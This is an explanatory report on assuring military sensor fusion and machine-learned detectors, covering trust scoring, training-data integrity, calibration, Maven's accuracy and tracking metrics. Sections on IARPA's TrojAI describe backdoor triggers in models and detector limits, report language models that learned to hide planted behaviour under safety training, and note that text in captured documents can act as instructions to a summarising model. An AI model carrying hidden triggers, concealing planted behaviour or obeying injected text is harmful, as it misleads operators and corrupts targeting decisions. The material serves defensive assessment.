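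Updating sources and tracks together would require a joint distribution over all of them, which is too complicated to compute. The software therefore updates the tracks using the sources' previous scores, then updates the sources using the new track scores. It treats the scores as independent. That assumption is doubtful when sensors from the same manufacturer share a flaw. Hallyburton and Pajic include this case among their possible attacks.

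In the last step, the software weights each source's data by its trust score. Suppose that two equally precise sensors report positions 50 metres apart and have trust scores of 0.9 and 0.1. If the weights are proportional to trust, the fused position is 5 metres from the trusted sensor's report, compared with 25 metres if the weights were equal. But if the distrusted sensor reported a false position 5 kilometres away, it would still shift the fused position by 500 metres. Trust weighting therefore does not replace the innovation gate, which would reject such a report outright.

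### A version for surveillance drones

Later in 2025 the Duke researchers adapted the method to surveillance drones in *Trust-Based Assured Sensor Fusion in Distributed Aerial Autonomy* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2025). Each drone carries a downward-facing camera, tracks objects on the ground and sends its tracks to nearby drones. Sending ten updates a second takes just under 35 kilobits per second, compared with nearly 500 megabits per second for uncompressed video. Each drone runs its own trust calculation to guard against dishonest sources, and combines matched tracks by covariance intersection to guard against double counting. The maritime drone system also uses covariance intersection, but that alone protects only against hidden correlation.

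Hallyburton and Pajic tested the method in CARLA, a driving simulator, randomly varying sensor noise, communications and attackers. They report that it improved the surveillance picture and could detect malicious drones. They stress that accurate prior information is important and that having more drones in an area helps because more of them can check each other. They have released the dataset, so others can repeat the tests.

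A buyer who sees a single accuracy figure for trust scores should ask what it measures. If it is the average closeness of the scores to their correct values, it can be high even when the scores don't clearly identify a compromised sensor. For example, if three uncompromised sensors each score a perfect 1.0 and a compromised one scores 0.48 instead of 0, the average closeness is 88 percent, yet the compromised sensor's score is near the middle of the scale. A detection rate requires a cut-off, such as 0.3, and separate counts of the compromised and uncompromised sensors that scored below it. Even a high detection rate against simulated attackers does not guarantee detection of an opponent who has studied the method and coordinates two sensors to report the same false data.

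### Who has to be honest

In a simulator, the sensor and the designers' model of it come from the same source, but in the field, camera lenses get dirty and networks deliver messages late. The aerial version leaves out delays and lost messages on the grounds that buffering can handle them. A buffer prevents messages from being lost, but the data in them still get older. A vehicle moving at 20 metres per second travels 40 metres in two seconds, so unless the software corrects for the delay, a drone reporting accurately over a slow link would look like one sending deliberately shifted detections. A realistic trial would replay recorded data from the actual sensors and network, with known faults added.

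The original MATE collects data and calculates trust on a central computer, which it assumes is sound. If an intruder controls that computer, the trust scores are worthless even if every sensor reports correctly. The aerial version has no such single point of failure, but each drone starts with its own tracks and judges its neighbours against them, so a misaligned drone could come to distrust every sound neighbour. Similarly, the Iranian missile unit whose display was off by more than 100 degrees would have found errors in every correctly aligned radar it was compared with. If a drone suddenly distrusts all its neighbours, this is better treated as a sign that the drone itself is faulty.

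Trust scores replace the need for an honest majority with a need for accurate prior trust. Hallyburton and Pajic point out that a few sources known to be secure can outweigh many uncertain ones. If weights are proportional to trust, a source at 0.95 outweighs one new source at 0.5, but three new sources that agree with each other outweigh it, with a combined weight of 1.5. The designer can give new sources less trust, but the system will then ignore a good new sensor for longer. Either way, someone has to choose the starting scores, and an assessor should ask what evidence supports them. A sensor's country of manufacture or years in service is weak evidence compared with a record of checks against known positions.

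### When the lone dissenter is right

A majority of sensors can also be wrong when none of them has been compromised. Suppose that four sensors cover an area and only the newest can detect a small, low-flying missile. That sensor starts with α = 8 and β = 2, a trust score of 0.8. In each update the other three fail to confirm its track, which yields a value of 0.1 at a confidence of 0.8. With ten updates a second and the multiplier of 3 for bad evidence, its score falls to 0.27 within one second. The starting numbers are made up, but the direction of the change does not depend on them. The software would discount the only sensor that was right, and would do so faster the more weight its designers had given to bad evidence.

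Whether the others' silence means anything depends on how well they could have seen the object. Assume that the new sensor reports a real object 90 percent of the time, that any of the four reports a non-existent one 1 percent of the time, and that their errors are independent. If each of the other three would detect the missile with a probability of 90 percent, one report and three silences favour a false alarm by about 11 to one:

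0.9 × 0.1³ / (0.01 × 0.99³) = 0.09

If each would detect it with a probability of only 30 percent, the same four readings favour a real missile by about 32 to one:

0.9 × 0.7³ / (0.01 × 0.99³) = 32

Only the assumption about the older sensors has changed, so the predicted field of view is the most important part of the method. To predict it, the software needs both the geometry and each sensor's chance of detecting this type of object at this distance and in this weather. Warnings matter most for new enemy weapons, but the scores are least dependable for them because nobody has reliable detection figures.

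Neither ratio includes the base rate. Real attacks are so rare that even with a ratio of 32 to one in favour, a false alarm may still be more likely, and most lone reports deserve their low scores. But hiding a lone report of a real attack is too dangerous for the software to delete a track merely because only one sensor reported it. The software can leave the disputed track out of automatic calculations and still display it, with the names of the sensor that reported it and those that should have detected it but didn't. Waiting for a second type of sensor to confirm a warning before acting on it has a similar weakness, since the second type may be unable to detect the threat.

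A buyer can test for this before accepting the software. The tester feeds in a recorded scene with a real object, removes that object from every sensor's data but one, and records how quickly the software lowers its trust in the remaining sensor and whether that sensor's track stays on the screen. The tester then repeats the trial with an invented object in one sensor's data to check for the opposite error. A setting that does well in one trial will often do badly in the other, so the supplier should have to report both results for the same setting.

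## Checking machine-learned detectors and the data they learned from

The software that interprets sensor data can be wrong even when every sensor works. For example, two cameras may photograph a fuel truck clearly, and a recognition model may label it a missile launcher in both images. The second label looks like confirmation, but it repeats the first mistake because the same model produced both labels.

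A fixed rule is easier to examine than a learned detector. Suppose a rule raises an alert when an object is above 50 kilometres and moving faster than 2,000 metres per second. A reviewer can read both numbers, ask where they came from and work out what the rule will do with any track. A learned detector depends on weights, which are thousands to billions of numbers that the training software adjusts until the outputs match the examples. Nobody can tell by reading the weights how the detector will treat an object unlike those examples. The detector's behaviour depends on training data that the supplier usually keeps and operators never see.

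Learned detectors can fail in four ways that need different defences:

| Fault | Example in a model that recognises missile launchers | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | Staff who prepared the training images mistook fuel trucks for launchers | Independent relabelling of a sample |
| Corrupted training data | Someone changed examples so that the model fails in circumstances they choose | Control over the dataset, and a search of the finished model |
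| Unfamiliar conditions | All the images date from summer, and a unit uses the model in snow | Software that flags unfamiliar inputs |
| Altered inputs | An opponent disguises a launcher | Tests on disguised objects, and a second kind of sensor |

### Wrong labels

Developers usually set aside some labelled examples to test the finished model. Random errors in these labels make the model look worse than it is. If it chooses between two classes and is right 90 percent of the time, but 5 percent of the test labels are wrong, its answers will match the labels only 86 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05).

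Consistent errors are more dangerous because they raise the model's test score. If the staff labelled every fuel truck as a launcher, the model learns the same mistake and the test counts it as correct, so the model could score 100 percent while misidentifying every fuel truck.

To find such errors, a second team has to label a random sample without seeing the original labels. The team also needs better evidence, such as photographs taken on the ground, because two teams looking at the same blurred image may make the same mistake. If the second team finds 20 errors in 400 labels, the true error rate probably lies between 3 and 8 percent. The team should sample each class separately, because a random sample of a large dataset may contain almost no launchers.

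Labels can also go out of date. If developers take them from an old target database, the model learns from the database's outdated entries. An image of the Minab school's soccer pitch with a military label would have been a training example with an outdated label, though nobody has reported that a model learned from the school's record.

### Records of the training data

*AI Data Security* (2025) is the main US and allied guidance on protecting training data. The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote it with other US agencies and partners in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It explains that integrity checks should extend to training because models learn their decision logic from data, so anyone who can manipulate the data can manipulate the logic.

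NSA advises developers to verify a dataset before they admit it, sign it on arrival and keep a hash of every raw item. They should record later changes in an append-only ledger, and whoever makes a change should sign it. If a developer crops an image and keeps the result, the cropped image becomes a new entry. Before each training run, developers should verify the database's certificate. If that check fails, they should abort the run and audit the whole database. A buyer who receives only a finished model should ask its developer to certify that the training data contained no known compromised material.

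These records are most useful after someone discovers a problem. If a supplier turns out to be unreliable, engineers can find every example it supplied and retrain the model without them. But hashes can't reveal a wrong label or corruption that occurred before the data was hashed, and certification covers only known compromises. NSA acknowledges that filtering malicious material out of very large datasets is "a best-effort endeavor" and that subtle edits can look valid to human reviewers.

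Inspecting a sample is a weak substitute for controlling the dataset. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes research in which corrupting 0.1 percent of a language model's initial training data had effects that survived later training. At that rate, a random sample of 1,000 examples has a 63 percent chance of including at least one corrupted example, and a sample of 3,000 has a 95 percent chance, but the inspector would still have to recognise the corrupted example.

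NSA also recommends software that removes statistically unusual examples before training. This can work when the corrupted examples are unusual. In missile warning, however, real launches are unusual too, so automatic removal could delete the examples that matter most for training. Having a person review whatever the software flags is safer.

Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025), an opinion article by a defence analyst, argues that programme managers should be able to reject a system that lacks documented training data, however well it performs. This is reasonable because good test scores can't rule out a consistent labelling error or a planted fault. The article also notes that every unit running the same model would repeat the same error, so a training fault would be a common-cause failure across the force.

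### Searching a finished model for hidden faults

Reese and colleagues wrote the final report of TrojAI, a programme of IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. The programme started in 2020 and looked for trojans, planted faults that stay dormant until a particular feature, the trigger, appears in the input. An ordinary accuracy test misses a trojan because the test inputs don't contain the trigger. IARPA wanted software that could "quickly, accurately, and robustly detect Trojans" before a model went into service.

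Evaluators trained sound and corrupted models, and research teams wrote detectors to tell them apart. The two best approaches were weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast, but it needs a reference set of similar models and becomes less effective as models grow. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model's behaviour to reconstruct a possible trigger. It takes much more computing but was arguably the most successful approach, especially on larger models.

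The main measure was the area under the ROC curve (AUC). *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) gives its usual range as 0.5, for no separation between sound and corrupted models, to 1.0, for perfect separation. An AUC of 0.9 means that, given one corrupted and one sound model, a detector will rate the corrupted one as more suspicious nine times out of ten.

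Four detectors scored a perfect 1.0 on the programme's test set of language models. When evaluators ran them on 12 models that included less reliable trojans, the results varied widely, and the worst was close to random guessing. Twelve models are too few for a precise score, but the drop shows that a perfect result on one test set may not carry over to a slightly different one. Results were more encouraging for an earlier set of models that answered questions about a text, where the typical detector's AUC fell by less than 0.05 with less reliable trojans.

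Detectors often overfitted, learning peculiarities of the test programme's models as well as signs of corruption. Many worked on a new model architecture but were very sensitive to training settings, such as the number of passes through the training data. A method that worked on images often failed on text. A military buyer who wants to scan a radar classifier would therefore need reference models of the same kind, trained in a similar way, and should ask the supplier for them.

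Trojan detectors also raise alarms on models that nobody has tampered with. If most cows in the training images stand on grass, a model may use the grass to recognise the cow. Reese and colleagues call such accidental shortcuts "natural" trojans, and found that they caused false positives. An alarm therefore does not prove sabotage, but developers should fix the shortcut whether it was planted or accidental, because an opponent could exploit either kind.

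Planted trojans are presumably rare, so most alarms from a scan for them will be false. If one model in 100 contains a trojan, a scan that catches 90 percent of trojans and flags 5 percent of sound models will flag 90 corrupted models and 495 sound ones in every 10,000. Only about 15 percent of its alarms will be correct. The scan is still useful if each alarm leads to a closer examination of the model.

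Removing a trojan is harder than finding it. Reese, who managed TrojAI, told AFCEA that training a smaller model to imitate a larger one was "a pretty reliable mitigation to remove some of the triggers". He and his colleagues conclude in the program's final report that complete removal remains unsolved and that defenders cannot be certain a repaired model is clean. A buyer who confirms a trojan should therefore have the model retrained from verified data, which is possible only if someone kept records of that data.

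### Inputs unlike the training data

A typical classifier can't answer "none of these". It calculates a raw score for each class it knows, raises the number e to the power of each score, and divides each result by their sum. Suppose that an image scores 5 for launcher, 2 for truck and 1 for bus:

confidence in launcher = e⁵ / (e⁵ + e² + e¹) = 148.4 / 158.5 = 94%

The percentages always add up to 100. If an image of a crane, a class missing from the model's training data, produces the same scores, the model still labels it a launcher at 94 percent.

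Separate software can test whether an input resembles the training data. One method uses the same calculation as the innovation test. Suppose a track's brightness is 4 standard deviations from the training average and its engine burn time is 1 standard deviation away. If the two features are independent and normally distributed, the track's score is 4² + 1² = 17. This is above the 99 percent threshold of 9.21, so the software flags the track as unfamiliar.

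Out of 6,500 potential missile events a month, the software would also flag about 65 ordinary ones by chance. It would miss a new missile whose brightness and burn time matched those of an old one, even if the two differed greatly in other ways. Adding features helps only if new weapons differ in the features the developers choose.

A new enemy missile is likely to look unfamiliar to the classifier, so the software should still show the operator tracks flagged as unfamiliar. It should omit the classifier's confidence score, which has little meaning for such inputs.

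Poor sensor data can also differ from the data a model was trained on. *War Machine Learning* (Vasankari, 2026), a dissertation by a former Finnish naval officer, reports that a model for sonar images failed because the sensor's data was poor. Software that flags unfamiliar inputs may detect this kind of failure, but fixing it requires a better sensor or training examples with the same defects.

Conditions can also change after a model enters service, which engineers call data drift. NSA advises operators to monitor inputs and outputs continuously, and suggests that gradual change is more likely to be drift and abrupt change more likely to be an attack. This is useful as a first guess but unreliable for diagnosis. One of NSA's own examples of drift is a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres, which is an abrupt change without an attacker. The outbreak of a war would also change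 the inputs overnight. An attacker could make changes slowly, and a dormant trojan leaves the outputs unchanged until its trigger appears.

### Inputs altered to mislead

Camouflage still works against learned detectors. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times in 2026 that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. This is a practitioner's estimate, not the result of a controlled test. He considered the technology effective in large offensives against unconcealed targets, so a model that does well against fixed bases may do badly against a dispersed army.

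Developers can add disguised objects to the training data, which helps against the disguises they thought of, but this defence can interfere with the search for trojans. Reese and colleagues found that the amount of training on deliberately misleading inputs sometimes correlated with false alarms on models without trojans. Anyone scanning a model trained this way should compare it with trojan-free models that had the same training.

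NSA suggests combining several distinct models. If a disguise fools each of three models 20 percent of the time and their errors are independent, it fools a majority of them about 10 percent of the time. If all three learned from the same images, their errors will tend to coincide and the figure may stay close to 20 percent. A buyer should therefore ask whether the models share training data as well as whether their designs differ. A different physical measurement is often a stronger check, since a decoy that looks like a launcher may not give off the same heat as a real one.

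Software can also monitor a model's internal calculations while it processes an input. Reese and colleagues tested this on language models with known trojans. When the planted response came immediately after the trigger, a simple monitor detected the trojan's activity with an average AUC of 0.998. When the response could come anywhere after the trigger, the average fell to 0.865. These monitors learned from labelled examples of the trigger, so the results don't show that they would detect an undiscovered trigger.

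### Training for an attack that has never happened

No warning satellite has recorded a large nuclear missile attack, so developers have to train models on other launches, such as missile tests, space rockets and missiles fired in regional wars, and fill the gaps with simulations.

A model trained on missile tests may learn features of the tests that an attack would not share. A country usually fires test missiles one or a few at a time from a small number of known ranges. If every training example of a missile comes from the same range, the model may learn to associate the missile with that place. It could then give a lower confidence score when the same type of missile is launched from a forest 2,000 kilometres away. Evaluators can check for this by changing the launch site in a recorded track, keeping the missile's motion and brightness the same, and seeing whether the classification changes.

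Developers can simulate launches from any site with any number of missiles, but every simulated launch shares the simulator's mistakes. Ten thousand simulated launches of 12 missile types contain many variations in weather and trajectory but only 12 designs. To estimate how a model will handle a new design, developers can train it on 11 types, test it on the twelfth, and repeat the process for each type. Even if the model recognises each type when it is left out of training, the failure rate on new types could still be as high as 22 percent, at 95 percent confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/12)). That figure assumes that new missiles resemble a random selection of old ones, but an enemy has good reason to build missiles that differ from them.

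Developers can also check how realistic a simulator is by training a second model to tell simulated launches from real ones. If the second model succeeds easily, the simulated launches differ from real ones in ways that the warning model may also have learned. If it fails, that is evidence that the simulator is realistic, but only for the types of launch for which real recordings exist.

Vasankari argues that data, more than algorithms, limit military AI, and found that some learned systems are hard to transfer to the real world because realistic simulators and operational data are lacking. His research did not cover missile warning, but the problem is probably worse there because the data contain no examples of the most important event. Militaries also lose data they could have kept. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven, recounts that people building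 a submarine-hunting algorithm found that the hard drives on the Navy's P-8 patrol aircraft were wiped after every mission.

Until better data exist, designers can run a fixed rule alongside the learned model and let either one flag a track for the operator. This saves less labour than letting the model remove tracks, but the rule can still flag a type of missile that was missing from the model's training data, if it is bright and fast enough.

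### What a confidence of 90 percent is worth

Testers measure calibration by collecting outputs with the same confidence score and counting how many were right. Suppose 700 of 1,000 alerts marked "90%" are right. The model is overconfident by about 20 percentage points, and with so many alerts, the true share is almost certainly between about 67 and 73 percent. If the testers had only ten such alerts and seven were right, the true share could be anywhere from 35 to 93 percent, and they couldn't rule out the claimed 90 percent. Missile warning has this problem because real events are so rare.

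Fusion software typically converts confidence into odds and multiplies the odds from independent sources. Assume that half the objects in the test were real. A score of 90 percent then means odds of nine to one, whereas the true odds are 700 to 300, or 2.33 to one. When several independent models with this fault agree, the error grows:

| Models that agree | Confidence the software calculates | Actual share right |
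|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 70% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 84% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 93% |

Suppose three models each report the same detection with 90 percent confidence, but such detections are correct only 70 percent of the time. If real and false detections are equally likely beforehand, software that treats the models as independent puts the risk of a mistake at one in 730. The actual risk is about one in 14 if the models really are independent. If they learned from the same data and make the same mistakes, their agreement adds no evidence. The actual risk is then three in 10, but the software still calculates one in 730.

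The rarity of real targets has an even larger effect. If only one candidate in 100 is real in service, the odds before the alert are 1 to 99. A single alert marked "90%" then has odds of 2.33 to 99, so it is right about 2 percent of the time. The software therefore needs the base rates in the training data and in service, and it must correct for the difference before it fuses the score with anything else.

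Developers can correct overconfidence by dividing the raw scores by a constant before converting them to percentages. In the launcher example, dividing 5, 2 and 1 by 2 reduces the confidence from 94 to 74 percent without changing the order of the classes. Developers choose the constant using labelled examples that the model did not train on. The constant is valid only in conditions similar to those in the examples, so a correction based on clear weather may leave the model badly overconfident in snow.

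An overall average can hide the problem. Suppose the model also marks 1,000 alerts "50%" and 700 of those are right. Its average confidence and average accuracy are now both 70 percent, although its confidence is off by 20 points at each level. An assessor should ask for the results at each confidence level and in each condition.

The Small Wars Journal article proposes showing operators the calibration error as a plus-or-minus band beside the score. This is better than showing the score alone, but a band suggests the true figure is as likely to be higher as lower. When testers know that alerts marked 90% are right 70% of the time, the display should show 70%.

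### Maven's published accuracy

The best-known accuracy figures for Maven come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. According to Military Times, Maven correctly identified objects about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and its rate fell below 30 percent in adverse conditions such as bad weather. Military Times gives no figure for analysts in those conditions, so the size of the gap there is unknown. The figures are at least two years old, and the models have probably changed since.

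Other figures are hard to reconcile with these. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cites a report of about 80 percent accuracy a week after the first combat trials began in the Middle East. Maven's early detections in Somalia were wrong more than half the time, according to Kraus (2026) in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book. Special operators there at first found the software useless and disconnected it. Both accounts may be true, since accuracy varies with location and type of object, and "accuracy" can mean different things.

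Accuracy can mean the share of real objects that the software finds or the share of its detections that are right. *Point, click, destroy* reports that long after Maven's deployment in Ukraine it still produced ten incorrect detections per square kilometre. Suppose Maven finds 60 percent of the 50 real vehicles in an area of 100 square kilometres. At the reported rate, it would mark 30 real vehicles and about 1,000 things that are not vehicles, so only about 3 percent of its marks would be right. This hypothetical example shows why a buyer needs both measures. Human review can remove false marks if reviewers examine each one, but one officer quoted by Kraus described agreeing with the algorithm in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept."

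More recent official figures mostly measure speed. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which runs Maven's image recognition, told The Cipher Brief that the delay in processing images had improved by 80 percent in a year. He called speed the best way to measure "what kind of a year you're having". Breaking Defense (2025) quoted him in May as saying that one unit's targeting cell had gone from hours to minutes in an exercise. Neither figure shows whether the detections became more accurate.

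In August 2024, DefenseScoop (2024) reported the launch of an NGA programme to accredit computer-vision models. Whitworth said in Defense Daily's *NGA Launches Accreditation Pilot for AI Models* that the accreditation evaluates how a programme develops and tests its models. MeriTalk reported that NGA had introduced a standard "model card", a document describing a model, and had accredited two models, one of them in Maven. By May 2026 the agency was inviting companies to a 90-day accreditation process, according to ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* (2026).

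Accreditation is better than a supplier's assurance because someone outside the company examines the testing. But users can't tell from the approval of a test procedure how often the model is right over snow or against camouflage. A commander should ask how the accredited model performed in the conditions where the unit will use it, and when it was tested.

### Language models that summarise and rank

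CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that Palantir's documentation lists generative AI alongside computer-vision detections among Maven's basic capabilities. A recognition model produces a label with a score, but a language model that combines many labels, reports and records into a paragraph or a ranked list can omit the uncertainty attached to each item.

Suppose a report describes a building as "probably a command post, last observed in 2019" and the summary calls it "a command post". The summary adds nothing, but it omits the doubt and the date. Testers can measure this by placing a known caveat in each of 100 sets of documents and counting how many summaries keep it. At a 5 percent omission rate, about 100 of 2,000 summaries would lack their caveats. Testers should count unsupported additions separately, because a model that rarely invents facts may still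 leave out important ones.

Testers can check a model's ranking of targets by giving it the same targets in a different order, or by rewording a record without changing its meaning. If the ranking changes, it depends partly on something irrelevant to the targets. A language model may also write that it is "90 percent confident". Because that number is generated text, testers should measure how often such statements are right before anyone uses it in a fusion calculation.

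Military Times reported that Claude ranked targets in Maven and drafted legal justifications for strikes. If a draft draws on the same target record as the ranking, it can't provide an independent check on that record. The lawyer who reviews the draft also needs the underlying evidence and its date.

Language models are also harder to check for planted faults. Reese and colleagues conclude that the number of possible text inputs and the subtlety of newer triggers make traditional detection computationally infeasible. They review experiments in which safety training failed to remove planted behaviour and sometimes taught models to hide it better. TrojAI did not evaluate models with more than seven billion parameters, and leading commercial models are generally much larger.

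A language model also receives its instructions and its data as the same kind of input, so a sentence in a captured document can act as an instruction. Developers can reduce the harm by giving the summarising model read-only access to records and by linking each statement in its output to a source. The links help only if someone opens the sources and checks the statements against them.

Test results apply only to the version tested. When the Pentagon replaced Anthropic with other suppliers, it would have learned little about the new models from measurements of Claude's omissions and rankings. A supplier's routine update can also make earlier results less informative, though to a lesser degree, so a contract should require notice of every update and time to repeat the tests.

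Vasankari found that military use of generative AI depends on commercial models poorly suited to military needs. He proposes federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. This would reduce dependence on commercial suppliers and let each organisation keep its secret data where it is. But it would also make the training data harder to inspect, because no participant could examine all of it.

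## Measuring the quality of the fused picture and testing it in service

A radar, a tracker and a classifier can each pass their own checks and still produce a poor picture together. For example, two radars may both track an aircraft correctly, but if the software fails to match their tracks, the commander sees two aircraft. To find such faults, testers fly aircraft that record their own positions, or simulate the flights, and compare every track in the fused picture with the true positions.

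### Eight attributes of an air picture

Single Integrated Air Picture (SIAP) is the US term for an air picture that all units in an area share. The SIAP System Engineering Task Force's *Single Integrated Air Picture (SIAP) Attributes Version 2.0* (2003) defines eight attributes for scoring it. Its formulas cover aircraft and cruise missiles, and a companion report covers ballistic missiles, which can split into several objects.

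Suppose ten aircraft are flying and a ship's picture contains 12 tracks. Eight aircraft have one track each, the ninth has two, the tenth has none, and the remaining two tracks are false. Of the eight aircraft with one track, the ship has identified six correctly and one wrongly, and has left one unidentified. The ninth aircraft's two tracks carry conflicting identities.

| Attribute | What it measures | Example |
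|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Share of real aircraft with a track | 9 / 10 = 90% |
| Clarity | Tracks per tracked aircraft, and share of tracks that are false | 10 / 9 = 1.11, and 2 / 12 = 17% |
| Continuity | How often an aircraft's track number changes, and its longest unbroken track as a share of its flight | Three numbers in 50 minutes of tracking is 2 changes; 24 unbroken minutes of a 60-minute flight is 40% |
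| Kinematic accuracy | Typical error in position and in velocity | Nine tracks 30 metres off and one 500 metres off: 161 metres |
| Identity completeness | Share of tracked aircraft with any identity | 8 / 9 = 89% |
| Identity correctness | Share of tracked aircraft with the right identity | 6 / 9 = 67% |
| Identity clarity | Share of tracked aircraft with conflicting identities | 1 / 9 = 11% |
| Commonality | Share of tracks that every unit holds with the same number, position and identity | 8 of 10 tracks = 80% |

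Testers measure kinematic accuracy as a root-mean-square error. They square each error, average the squares and take the square root. Squaring gives large errors extra weight, so in the example one bad track raises the result from 30 metres to 161.

Averaging over time can hide the most important failure. The Task Force weights completeness by the number of objects present, so that long quiet periods don't dominate the score. But if 20 aircraft fly for ten hours under perfect tracking and a cruise missile crosses the area untracked in five minutes, completeness is still 12,000 / 12,005 object-minutes, or 99.96 percent. The Task Force scores identity separately for friendly, hostile and neutral aircraft, and testers should do the same for completeness.

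The scores also depend on the rule for matching tracks to real aircraft. The misaligned Iranian display would have shown an airliner 12 kilometres away at a point about 19 kilometres from its true position. A tester who matches tracks only within 5 kilometres would count that airliner as missed and its track as false. With a limit of 20 kilometres, the same picture would score as complete and free of false tracks, but very inaccurate. Two suppliers' scores are therefore comparable only if both used the same matching rule.

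### Faults that leave most scores intact

A single fault often lowers one or two attributes and leaves the others at their best values:

| Fault | What gets worse | What can stay perfect |
|---|---|---|
| All units receive the same radar data, shifted by 300 metres | Kinematic accuracy | Completeness, commonality |
| An airliner's track carries a hostile label | Identity correctness | Identity completeness, kinematic accuracy |
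| Two aircraft cross and the software swaps their track numbers | Continuity | Completeness, clarity |
| One ship loses its data link | Commonality, and completeness on that ship | Accuracy of the remaining tracks |
| Software hides faint tracks to reduce false alarms | Completeness | Clarity, which may even improve |

Commonality does not show that the picture is accurate, because units that share the same wrong track agree perfectly. The Task Force's default tolerances were also so loose that two units could place the same aircraft at altitudes 20,000 feet apart and still count as agreeing.

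No attribute measures timeliness, because the military's requirements had left the standard for it "to be determined". The Task Force reasoned that delays would lower the scores for the eight existing attributes. This is true for fast objects, whose reported positions soon fall well behind their actual ones, but a delay in reporting that a parked launcher has raised its missile would barely affect any of the scores.

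The Task Force also measures the data a unit could display, not what its screen shows. If an operator has filtered out slow aircraft, the attributes may be perfect even though the operator sees none of those aircraft.

### The OSPA score and what it hides

Researchers who compare tracking methods often want one number instead of eight. The usual choice is optimal subpattern assignment (OSPA), which *Optimal Subpattern Assignment Metric for Multiple Tracks (OSPAMT Metric)* (2018) defines as follows. The software matches tracks to real objects to minimize the total distance between them, capping each distance at a chosen penalty. It adds the full penalty for each track or object left over, then divides the total by the number of tracks or the number of objects, whichever is larger.

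Suppose there are two real objects with tracks 100 and 200 metres off, one false track, and a penalty of 1,000 metres:

OSPA = (100 + 200 + 1,000) / 3 = 433 metres

No track is 433 metres off, and quite different pictures get the same score:

| Picture | Calculation | OSPA |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects, tracks 100 and 200 metres off, one false track | (100 + 200 + 1,000) / 3 | 433 m |
| Three objects, tracks 100 and 200 metres off, one object missed | (100 + 200 + 1,000) / 3 | 433 m |
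| Three objects, each track 433 metres off | (433 + 433 + 433) / 3 | 433 m |

OSPA gives a false track and a missed object the same penalty, although for a warning centre a false track may mean a needless alert and a missed object may mean an attack without warning. A supplier can also change the score by changing the penalty. The first picture scores 200 metres with a penalty of 300 metres, and 1,767 metres with a penalty of 5,000 metres.

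This is the first-order version. The second-order version squares the distances and the penalty, averages them and takes the square root, which raises the first picture's score to 592 metres. Readers need to know the order and the penalty to interpret a published score.

Researchers can split the first-order score into a location part and a counting part, as *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Planning for Jointly Discovering and Tracking Mobile Object* (2019) does. In the first picture, location errors contribute 300 / 3 = 100 metres and the false track contributes 333 metres. According to *A New Optimal Subpattern Assignment (OSPA) Metric for Multi-target Filtering* (2023), this split is usually unnecessary for evaluating performance but may be informative. For a warning system it should be compulsory, although it can still mislead. If the software misses one of two aircraft and invents a track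 50 kilometres away, the number of tracks still equals the number of aircraft, so the counting part is zero and OSPA records the missed aircraft as a location error.

OSPA also ignores track labels, as *The LOCATA Challenge* (2019) points out, so swapping two identities doesn't change the score. In a busy picture, it gives little weight to a single failure. If software tracks 99 of 100 aircraft perfectly and misses the last, the score is 10 metres, the same as if it had tracked all 100 with an error of 10 metres each.

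*Generalized optimal sub-pattern assignment metric* (Rahmathullah, García-Fernández and Svensson, 2016) proposes a score, GOSPA, that avoids some of these problems. GOSPA is not divided by the number of objects, and it penalises location errors, missed objects and false tracks separately. In its usual first-order form, each missed object or false track adds half the penalty, here 500 metres. If the software tracks one aircraft with an error of 100 metres, misses a second and reports a distant false track, GOSPA is 100 + 500 + 500 = 1,100 metres, and a tester can see where each part came from. GOSPA still gives a miss and a false track the same weight, so the tester should report the three parts as well as the total.

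### Scoring the trust scores

Source trust scores need a separate test, because a fused picture can be accurate by luck while the software assigns high trust to the wrong sensor. In a simulation, the tester knows which sensors are compromised. Hallyburton and Pajic used this knowledge to score the trust curves of their Multi-Agent Trust Estimator.

They convert each curve into a cumulative one, which gives the probability that trust is at or below each value. For a sound source, they measure the area above the cumulative curve, which is 1 if all the probability is at full trust. For a compromised source, they measure the area below it, which is 1 if all the probability is at zero. They score tracks the same way, using the area above the curve if the track matches a real object and the area below it if not.

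The area above the cumulative curve equals the average trust, which is the source's trust score. A source with a score of 0.77 therefore gets 0.77 if it is sound and 0.23 if it is compromised, regardless of how uncertain the score is. For example, a new source with α = β = 1 and a source with α = β = 100 both get 0.5, although the software has almost no evidence about the first and a great deal of mixed evidence about the second. A tester should also report the width of the curve and the time between the start of an attack and the fall in trust.

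Hallyburton and Pajic reported that their trust measures detected compromised sources with nearly 90 percent accuracy, and that the method removed 94 percent of the OSPA error that attacks had added. If an attack raised a picture's error from 100 metres to 433, removing 94 percent of the increase would bring the error down to about 120 metres.

### A sequence of tests

Testing should start with known good data. Testers replay recordings for which they have the true positions, and score every attribute. They also count the warnings from the integrity checks, all of which are false because the data is good. If there are no false warnings in 300 hours, the true rate could still be as high as one per 100 hours at 95 percent confidence, or about 88 a year for a system that runs continuously.

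Next, the testers inject faults whose size and starting time they know. They might rotate one radar's data by a degree, delay a feed by two seconds, send a report twice or insert an expired site record. For each fault, they record which attribute fell, which check reported it, how long that took and whether the software identified the right source. They also inject smaller versions of the fault to find the smallest error each check can detect. If a check catches all 29 of 29 randomly chosen cases of a fault, the testers can say with 95 percent confidence that it catches at least 90 percent of such cases.

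Hallyburton and Pajic's experiment is a useful model. They ran the fusion software with and without their defence, on both normal and attacked scenes. The runs on normal scenes show any loss of performance the defence causes when there is no attack. They also randomly varied which source was compromised, how many objects the attacker invented or hid, and when the attack began, to avoid tuning the software to one case. But they added the attacks to recorded data, so no vehicle could respond by moving for a better view. Exercises with real equipment are needed to test such responses.

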